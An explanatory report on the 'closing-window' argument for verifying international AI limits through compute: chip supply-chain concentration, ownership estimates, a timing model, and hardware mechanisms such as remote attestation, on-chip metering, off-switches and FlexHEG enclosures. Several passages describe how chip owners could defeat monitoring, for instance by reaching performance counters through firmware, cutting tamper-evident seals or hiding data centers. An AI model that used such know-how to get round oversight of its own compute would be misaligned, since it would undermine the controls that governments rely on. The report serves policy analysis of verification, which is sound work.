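# The closing-window argument for compute-based AI verification

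## Compute-based verification and the claim that its time is limited

Compute-based verification is a proposed way for states that agree to limit AI development to check on one another. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. Techniques for looking inside an AI model are still too weak to prove much about it to a distrustful outsider, so the most developed proposals have inspectors monitor specialized chips and the data centers that hold them. Some researchers who favor this approach think it can work only while few firms make and own the chips and while building a dangerous AI system takes a great many of them, and they think both conditions are becoming less true. The window is the period in which states could still set up such verification and rely on it. According to the closing-window argument, that period is short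 enough, and preparation slow enough, that preparation has to begin now.

### From chip design to data center

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits and sends the finished layout to a fab, a chip factory that another company usually owns. The fab prints the layout, layer by layer, onto discs of silicon. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. During packaging, technicians cut the disc into individual chips and join each one to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. After testing, server makers mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and a cloud company or AI developer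 wires thousands of machines together in a data center.

Each kind of verification tool enters at a different point on a chip's route from design to data center. An on-chip verification feature has to be in the design before the fab makes the chip. A retrofit, such as a tamper-detecting power meter, can be added to a data center that is already running. Chips are easiest to count as they leave the fab, because they all come out through a few sites, and they get harder to count with every resale.

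### Why chips and not data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for watching chips by comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI on four properties.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. A published algorithm has neither trait. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Its supply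 chain is also concentrated in very few firms. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, data low on detectability and supply-chain concentration, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

None of this would help if compute had little effect on what an AI system can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, therefore begins its list with a fifth property, that compute is necessary. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months for over a decade, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years by Sastry and colleagues' count. Developers paid for it because more compute reliably improved performance.

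Even the favorable account has limits. A builder could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, though in early 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Finding a data center also does not reveal what its chips are computing.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, whereas enforcement stops or punishes violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with taxes. The tax code sets the rule, withholding from wages enforces it in advance, and an audit verifies afterwards whether people paid.

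For AI chips, the audit involves two different jobs. One is to check the declared uses of compute. A state lists its data centers, and the other side wants to know that the chips there do only what the agreement permits, for instance that nobody is running a training job above the compute threshold, the amount of computing at which the rules begin to apply. Billing records already provide some evidence of this. In a 2023 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim noted that Netflix rents its computing from Amazon, a direct competitor, because Amazon cannot see what its customers run. Amazon does know how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, and Heim thought that this information alone would help a regulator a great deal. Stronger assurance requires on-chip features, retrofits, or on-site inspectors.

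Inspectors must also rule out undeclared compute, or at least any amount large enough to matter. They need a baseline inventory, the first agreed count of who holds which chips and where, and after that a record of every new chip leaving the fabs. Legacy chips are difficult to account for because they predate verification features and nobody monitors them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. He adds that even a state that has registered all its chips must still convince its rivals that it has done so, and they will ask about its military sites. He finds some comfort in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

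If the monitoring of declared chips turns out to be untrustworthy, Barnett's crude fallback is to disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Everyone then loses the use of existing AI systems, but this option is available at any time. No such fallback exists for hidden chips. Even the best conceivable on-chip feature, installed in every declared chip, would give inspectors no information about older chips at a site they don't know about. Most of the time pressure in the closing-window argument therefore comes from the need to find undeclared chips.

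### The argument in steps

Its proponents seldom set the argument out as a whole. Put together from their work, it has five premises.

1. Few firms make AI chips, and large, visible owners hold most of them. This is what gives governments a handle, both for counting chips and for getting new features into them.
2. Verification tools take years to build and install. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip solutions to need "a few years" before they cover a sufficient fraction of the world's compute.
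3. Unmonitored chips pile up in the meantime, because every chip sold before the tools arrive joins the legacy stock.
4. The compute needed for any given dangerous capability falls as algorithms improve. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, draw the consequence: as the power and cost behind a capability shrink, developing it becomes less detectable and harder to deny to anyone.
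5. Lost control is hard to regain. Nobody can easily call back scattered chips, and nobody can unpublish a training method.

The conclusion is that work on verification must start now, even if no government has yet decided to limit anything. This is important to the argument's appeal, because people can accept it to keep the option of limits open without supporting a halt.

Let $U$ be the compute that all unmonitored chips could deliver over the length of a training run, and $Q$ the compute needed to train a system of the dangerous kind. Once $U \geq Q$, counting chips can no longer rule out a violation, provided the owners can use those chips together on one job. Premises 3 and 4 together bring this point closer than either does alone, because $U$ rises while $Q$ falls. The comparison does not depend on the share of the world's chips under monitoring. Barnett likewise argues that even if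 large data centers continue to hold the great majority of chips, the absolute number outside them can become sufficient for a large secret run.

The timing condition is simple to write down. Count everything in years from today. Let $R$ be the research time for a verification tool, $P$ the time to get it into production, and $I$ the time to install it across enough of the world's chips. Let $C$ be the time until concentration lapses, and $D$ the time until the AI capability of concern arrives. The tool comes in time only if

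$$R + P + I < \min(C, D).$$

If governments wait $s$ years before starting, they need

$$s < \min(C, D) - (R + P + I).$$

The right-hand side of the second line is the slack. If it is zero or negative, even starting immediately is too late for that tool, though a cruder tool that takes less time to develop and deploy might still be ready in time. Inspecting a known building requires almost no research, while a new on-chip feature requires all three stages. The stock of legacy chips lengthens $I$ because there are more chips to replace or retrofit, and falling compute needs shorten $D$ because more developers can reach the capability sooner.

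It is less obvious why the condition includes $D$ than why it includes $C$. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, which Barnett puts at perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model runs on only a few. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up about a terabyte for the largest openly available systems, and ordinary training leaves copies of them on many machines. No one knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. An agreement signed after a catastrophically dangerous model exists would therefore have to police small clusters everywhere, which is much harder than policing the enormous clusters used for training.

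### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

The claim has hardened over three years, and what its authors expect to close the window has changed along the way.

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, the concern came mainly from Wiblin, who worried that better algorithms would one day let a home computer do what had taken a supercomputer. The episode's written summary puts that day "a decade or two" off. Heim was less precise, saying that governing compute "buys us a couple of more years" and then mentioning "10, 20, 30". He wanted hardware mechanisms rolled out quickly, partly because research remained to be done, but much of the conversation was about what should replace compute governance once it stopped working. A similarly mild commentary at Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and treats chip controls as a way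 to buy time because it assumes that technology eventually spreads past any chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues also gave no date, but wrote that compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a global system for halting training runs above a threshold. They warned that the window for effective intervention might close "possibly within just a few years", citing a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. This warning is a claim about $D$, so it depends on the forecast being right, not on how long TSMC keeps its position. They also concede that some of their mechanisms, especially hardware modifications, are not ready for use.

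The claim about $C$ comes from Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, collected 20 hardware-level mechanisms from the literature and rated each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He then asked which of them suit domestic regulation, bilateral deals, a multilateral treaty or industry self-regulation. The result is a mismatch. What works today, such as cloud billing records and customer identity checks that need little further work, serves a regulator with legal authority over domestic firms. A treaty between rivals needs tools like these:

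- on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs
- proof-of-training protocols, which let a developer show how it produced a model without handing the model over
- hardware off-switches, which disable a chip whose license has lapsed

All of them still require research. Ansari uses an estimate from earlier work that development and deployment will take roughly six to eight years. He compares this with a window that ends around 2032 in his pessimistic case and 2036 in his optimistic one, and concludes that there is "essentially no margin for delay".

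The mismatch is real but narrower than that summary suggests. Ansari's list of core treaty mechanisms also includes physical inspection and controls on the upstream supply chain, and he rates inspection, fab monitoring and restrictions on chipmaking equipment as deployable now. The missing mechanisms are mainly those that would spare states from having foreign inspectors constantly on site. This gap still matters because inspection is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The two closing dates deserve less weight. Ansari presents them as scenarios in which distributed training (training one model across several separate sites) and new fabs in restricted countries weaken the leverage of today's chipmakers, and he does not derive them from a model of the chip industry. He acknowledges that his readiness ratings are his own reading of published work, not an expert panel's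 verdict, and classified projects may be further along.

### MIRI's account of how the window closes

Barnett's paper, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is the fullest treatment and in one respect the most cautious, since it gives no closing date. He imagines a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather all sizable clusters into monitored data centers, track chip production, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify all of this internationally. He then identifies 15 pathways that could make such a regime impossible and rates how far each could be reversed.

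| Group | Pathway | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips become untrackable | Difficult |
| Hardware | New production becomes untrackable | Difficult |
| Hardware | Owners subvert chip monitoring | Reversible |
| Threshold | Distributed training | Difficult |
| Threshold | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |
| Threshold | New paradigms and inference scaling | Almost impossible |
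| Threshold | Research restrictions fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Development | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release of the weights | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release of autonomous systems | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Social dependence on AI and public support for it | Difficult |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse verification | Reversible |
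| Politics | Weak deterrence and enforcement | Reversible |
| Politics | Geopolitical change | Difficult |

The third threshold pathway involves inference scaling, which means letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem to get better answers. This raises capability without a larger training run. The political pathways range from companies lobbying against restraint to a war between the United States and China, which would end any talks on mutual inspection.

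The pathways reinforce one another. Untracked hardware makes distributed training and algorithmic progress more dangerous because it leaves more chips available to exploit. All three hardware pathways and three of the four threshold pathways can lead directly to the development, and then the release, of a catastrophically dangerous model. The fourth threshold pathway, failed research restrictions, leads there indirectly by letting the other three proceed.

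All five "almost impossible" ratings are for knowledge or software, not chips. This is in slight tension with Barnett's text, where he writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but the order of severity seems right because governments can in principle buy back or confiscate hardware. If that order is right, premise 5 is strongest for algorithms and finished models, which chip verification can guard only indirectly, and weaker for chips.

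Barnett cites several trends as evidence that the window is closing. Chips are spreading through smuggling and lawful sales, and although most remain in US data centers, the absolute number in smaller countries is growing fast. Companies keep publishing methods for distributed training. They are also racing to automate AI research, and the models they build in the process could soon be dangerous themselves. He admits that no one can say how much proliferation is too much, or recognize the decisive model before someone has trained it, so there may be no visible point of no return. He infers from this that governments should act early. That inference is reasonable where early action has few downsides, and much less so where it has serious ones, so its strength depends largely on what he asks governments to do.

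He makes five recommendations. First, governments should track existing AI hardware by finding stockpiles at home and abroad and cracking down on smuggling, and should require the next generation of chips to carry location features that owners cannot switch off. They should also steer small buyers toward renting in the cloud, so that the chips stay in a few large facilities. Second, they should keep the supply chain concentrated, chiefly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. Third, they should fund or mandate chip monitoring that can tell training from inference (running a finished model) and can withstand attack by a state, which present prototypes cannot. Fourth, they should track AI capabilities through mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, possibly with resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. Fifth, they should begin diplomacy,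 above all between Washington and Beijing, perhaps by exchanging the locations of major data centers.

Barnett calls the costs of this program "relatively small" but doesn't estimate them. That is plausible for reporting rules and research grants, but less so for limits on direct chip sales and permanent controls on equipment, at least for the firms and countries they would restrict. He notes that the same infrastructure would serve a government that wanted only to slow or steer AI development, so the money would not be wasted even if development were never halted. The infrastructure would be less useful to governments that accept lower assurance, such as those that rely mainly on legal liability.

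### Two families of objection

Critics of the argument disagree about whether it overstates or understates how long the window will stay open. Some hold that the window is wider than proponents claim. They dispute premise 4 by citing a point that Sastry and colleagues themselves made, that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls while the compute needed for the most capable system keeps rising. If the danger lies at the frontier, it therefore stays in large, visible clusters. These critics also question how soon premise 1 will stop being true. Haydn Belfield, in a passage that Ansari quotes, writes that domestic production of advanced chips in China is "years if not decades away". They dispute premise 2 in cases where simpler tools could do the job sooner. In terms of the timing condition, these objections imply a larger right-hand side or a smaller left-hand side.

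Others argue that the window never existed. They too mainly dispute premise 1, but because they think a short list of chipmakers never gave anyone real control over computing. Ansari reports that Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. A second version of the objection disputes premise 2, denying that any amount of time would produce hardware that a state could trust in a rival's hands. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for chip-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". If the experts who consider it impossible are right, $R$ is infinite for these tools, and starting early would not help.

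## How concentrated chipmaking and chip ownership are

The first premise of the closing-window argument is that the supply chain is concentrated, which is truer of some steps than others. One company builds EUV lithography machines, one does nearly all leading-edge fabrication, three make almost all high-bandwidth memory, five design most of the chips, and five own 71% of the computing power. Concentration could decline at different speeds at these steps, and it supports different verification tools at each.

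### Machines, fabs, packaging and memory

ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), cannot buy these machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese substitutes for ASML's machines until after 2030.

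Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), but that total includes older processes for power chips and display drivers, so it understates TSMC's hold on AI chips. TSMC's revenue share was up from 70.4% two quarters earlier, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Over the same half year, Samsung's share fell from 7.1% to 5.9%, and SMIC's rose from 5.2% to 5.4%.

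A newcomer with the right machines would still have to learn to use them well. Defects fall more or less evenly across a disc of silicon, so the fraction of working chips, $Y$, falls exponentially with chip area $A$:

$$Y = e^{-dA}$$

where $d$ is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimeter. A 665 mm² piece of silicon then works about 26% of the time, and a 400 mm² piece about 45%. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made roughly this reduction between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was its growing dependence on SMIC's less mature process.

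TSMC has rivals in making the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those devices were PC and phone processors, and neither company has a share of AI chipmaking comparable to TSMC's.

In TSMC's packaging method, called CoWoS, the logic die (the piece of silicon that computes) and its memory sit side by side on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, and a failure at this stage can waste several expensive parts at once. Packaging may be the easiest of TSMC's positions for competitors to copy. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that "CoWoS-like" processes would supply 28% of 2026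 capacity, and said two other packagers, Amkor and SJ Semiconductor, were expanding. It also considered shortages unlikely in 2026, but TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the shortage continued in April.

High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Making it involves stacking memory dies, which is difficult. By the end of 2025, this memory had grown to about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost. Epoch AI describes all three companies as effectively sold out and expects the bottleneck to last through 2027. New suppliers are entering more visibly here than at other steps in chipmaking. China's CXMT and the smaller XMC have begun production, but they are two generations behind. Epoch AI uses projections in which CXMT's memory lines for AI chips grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000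 in 2028.

### Who designs the chips

Chips differ too much in computing power to be compared by count alone, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiply by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy because it ignores memory and software.

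A chart on Voronoi, a data graphics site, uses this unit to break down the capacity that five designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Designer | New capacity, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The chart's figures fit Epoch AI's own sales estimates where the two can be compared. However, the Huawei figure is probably an annual total divided by four, which would miss any growth during the year. It is almost exactly a quarter of the 530,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in all of 2025.

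Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments by dividing the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. Its model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the three million that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stated publicly. This undercount makes Nvidia's share of new capacity look too small, but counting only five designers makes it look too large. Epoch AI thinks the designers it does not track hold less than 10% of the world's stock. Allowing for both errors, Nvidia's share of new capacity was probably between 60% and 70%.

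Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000. That would put Huawei's output at 3.8% of Nvidia's, down from 4.5% based on the chart's figures. Google may be gaining. Epoch AI also reports that TPU shipments rose about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are of the accumulated stock, not of new purchases. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, and their share had fallen.

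Epoch AI gets these numbers by dividing total chip sales among buyers. Nvidia regularly discloses that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending to help split that half among them. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies, and all Huawei chips to China.

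Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. It doesn't fully break down its large "Other" category. Its figures for China exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to around 8% or 9%. None of these gaps seems large enough to overturn the finding that ownership became more concentrated over those two years.

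That finding counts against the idea that chips are steadily spreading to more owners. Ownership probably became more concentrated even as the number of designers grew partly because Google and Amazon began making chips in volume and kept them. The trend could reverse. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Broadcom, which manages TPU production for Google, plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Export policy can also shift ownership faster than any new factory. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

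### More fabs, more designers, more owners

When proponents of the argument warn that chips are "diffusing", they may mean that more fabs can make them, more companies design them, or more people own them. Each of these changes would damage a different part of verification.

More fabs would make it harder to count new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking sufficient today because inspectors would need to watch only TSMC, three memory makers and ASML, and because governments could halt production there if tracking failed. They think nobody could now build a secret fab for frontier AI chips. How much a new fab would complicate counting depends largely on where it is. If Intel or Samsung made more AI chips, inspectors would have a few more large, well-known plants to visit, but chips made in a country outside the agreement would go uncounted. Having few suppliers also doesn't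 guarantee an accurate count. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, cited by Epoch AI, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, although export controls were supposed to keep such parts from Huawei.

Having more chip designers would mainly make verification features built into chips harder to adopt. Governments that wanted a location check or a usage meter in every new chip would need Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei each to build one into a different architecture, and inspectors would have to trust all five versions. Counting chips would be much less affected. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the growth of in-house design has added few places where chips need to be counted.

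More owners would make the baseline inventory, on-site inspection and the search for hidden capacity harder. Billing records would also help less, because they are most useful when a few cloud companies rent to everyone else. Ownership data only loosely capture the number and size of sites, which matter to inspectors here, because one hyperscaler can run dozens of data centers and many small owners can share a building. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting hidden capacity is the first task to become intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Chips with no known owner already complicate that search.

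By these measures, the first premise holds best for fabs. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated. Chip ownership became more concentrated, at least until the end of 2025, which is the opposite of the trend that would close the window.

### Whether concentration will last, and whether that is enough

Skeptics of the closing window can use these numbers to make a good case that governments have time to develop verification tools properly if concentration lasts well into the 2030s. Epoch AI's projections support them as far as 2030. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could reach about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, when Nvidia may be producing nearly 100 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, where Chinese memory production for AI chips grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That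 is still no more than 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures imply a gap that is very large, but smaller than that. A hundred times Huawei's 2025 output would be 53 million H100-equivalents, which is more than half of even Nvidia's projected total for 2028. The projections are also of little use for the years after 2030, which include both of Ansari's closing dates, 2032 and 2036. Huawei's first AI chip with vertically stacked logic is not due until 2030, and Chinese lithography machines might arrive later.

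Barnett replies that the absolute amount of unmonitored compute matters, not its share. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a group whose share of sales halved in a year would still receive 25% more compute than the year before. The share of compute owned outside the five hyperscalers fell from 37% to 29%, but the amount still grew if the world's stock rose by more than 28%. The stock must have risen by more than that, since Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Google's holdings imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which would put some 5.8 million outside the five.

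Huawei is a useful test of the reply because its share is so small. Its estimated production for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, for research, training and serving its users combined. On paper, Huawei's production for 2026 is more than double that later total. A developer with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

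Huawei's expected 2026 output is less useful in practice than its total computing power implies. Half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei that year are a version with slower memory, designed for the first stage of running a finished model, when it reads the user's prompt. Each delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, so excluding them removes about 375,000 H100-equivalents and leaves around 500,000. Huawei's software is another obstacle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The chips will also go to many buyers, who would have to pool them for a single large project.

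Even the reduced figure is several times the 100,000 GPUs at the top of Barnett's range for a frontier training cluster, although the GPUs in that cluster would be newer and faster. The reply therefore shows that Huawei's output is not negligible, despite its 4% share. It is less decisive if only the most advanced AI systems at any given time are dangerous, because the computing power available to leading developers is growing quickly. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei's annual output is set to grow by about two-thirds in 2026.

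Monitoring Huawei's output would depend on China's cooperation. Huawei relies on SMIC for fabrication and on a couple of domestic memory makers, so its supply chain is about as narrow as Nvidia's. If China joined an agreement and admitted inspectors to those plants, the inspectors could count new Huawei chips much as they would count Nvidia's at TSMC. If China stayed out, around 1.5 million chips a year would enter use with no record kept outside China, even if TSMC kept its 90% share.

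## How long it takes to build verification into new chips

A feature built into a chip could give inspectors evidence they can't get by counting chips at the fab, for example of where the chip is or how much computation it has done. But a chipmaker has to design the feature in, and then chips without it have to fall out of use. Published estimates for the whole process range from about three years to twelve, and much of that range comes from different definitions of when the process is finished.

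### The features at stake

Secure boot is a familiar chip security feature. The manufacturer uses a secret key to sign the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs its components. At startup the chip checks the signature and will not load firmware that fails. Many chips also have rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Together these features make it hard to remove a rule the manufacturer has put in the firmware, such as one that disables the chip unless someone renews its license.

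Remote attestation lets an inspector check from a distance what software a machine has loaded. The chip keeps a private key in protected memory and uses it to sign a record of the code and data that its owner loads. The inspector compares the signed record with the owner's logs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, though they doubt it would withstand attack by a determined state. Attestation also doesn't stop an owner from running other software and leaving it out of the report.

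The cheapest metering design Ansari compares would adapt the performance counters that Nvidia already puts in the H100 for debugging. He considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, who could reach the counters through the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorized computation, and it shuts off essential circuits when the allowance runs out. Ansari says a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

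*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. The guarantee processors in a cluster pool their records and sign a summary, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. The inspector learns nothing else about the model. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its keys and can no longer sign anything. It could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

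A simpler, tamper-evident enclosure would only show that someone had opened it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this is sufficient for verification where inspectors can visit. It would probably be faster to develop, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. States that want to bind their future behavior need an enclosure with those features, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught can cut a tamper-evident seal.

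### From specification to working chip

The work begins with a specification, which must settle seemingly trivial questions, such as whether to count the calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer leaves these out and reports $10^{25}$ operations when the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A meter that counts everything would make this honest report look false, but a rule that tolerates the difference would let a dishonest developer use it for other work. Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for FlexHEG, from an accurate clock to compatibility with liquid cooling. They guess that developers would accept 1–2% in extra cost under ordinary conditions, and perhaps 20% with high-level political backing.

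Engineers then write code that describes the circuits, and software turns it into a physical layout. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that a one-line change to a signal that feeds many circuits can affect placement and timing across a large area, and engineers may have to repeat tests that the design had already passed. Adding thousands of blocks that can each halt essential circuits seems to be that kind of change.

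At tape-out, the designer sends the final layout to the fab, which makes the masks it uses to print each layer. Fixing a hardware mistake after this point requires new masks and another trip through the fab. Such mistakes are common. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. A design-software vendor sponsored the survey, which relied on self-reports and covered custom chips in general, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia in particular. Still, it is some reason to give more weight to the upper end of a development estimate than to the lower end.

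AI tools might shorten the design stage. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reports producing tested circuit code up to 50 times faster in one selected workflow. Wang objects that the rest of the process doesn't speed up with it. As an illustration, if this work took a fifth of a 24-month schedule, making it 50 times faster would cut the schedule to a little over 19 months. Fabrication and testing of the finished chip would take as long as before.

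Fabrication takes months, and packaging and testing follow. A verification feature adds another task, convincing a rival state that the manufactured chip matches the published design and has no hidden circuit for cheating or spying. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers so that two can outvote one that misbehaves. Both are far easier for a small, simple processor than for a whole AI chip, which is a good reason to keep the guarantee processor separate.

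Even after new chips are released, developers take time to train models on them. The first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips came about a year after the chips' release.

### What the published estimates count

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years of serious effort by leading firms. The low figure is believable because chipmakers already sell much of the technology. Apple uses on-chip checks to keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The main remaining work is hardening these features against a well-funded owner with physical possession of the chip. Ansari, citing the same report, adds another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the features.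 The total of 5.5 to 8 years is the basis for the six to eight that he compares with his closing dates.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that getting FlexHEG into all leading chip designs will take 1 to 4 years from when manufacturers start working on it in earnest. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, but some sources say a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. Petrie and Aarne then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. This second estimate has a much firmer basis than the first because it comes from Epoch AI's data on how successive Nvidia generations replaced one another.

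Scher and Thiergart expect at least two years of development if the AI chip itself needs better security, and then more than a year before the new chips make up most of the stock. They estimate that a guarantee processor and enclosure fitted beside an existing chip design would take one to two years to develop, plus a year for mass production and installation. This route is faster because the processor can be far less powerful than an AI chip and doesn't have to wait for the AI chip's next tape-out. For FlexHEG mechanisms of any kind, they give a range of two to five years. They describe all of these estimates as rough and base them on published work and conversations with experts.

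| Source | What gets built | Development | Spread through the stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with Ansari's deployment figure | Hardened on-chip security | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG inside new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
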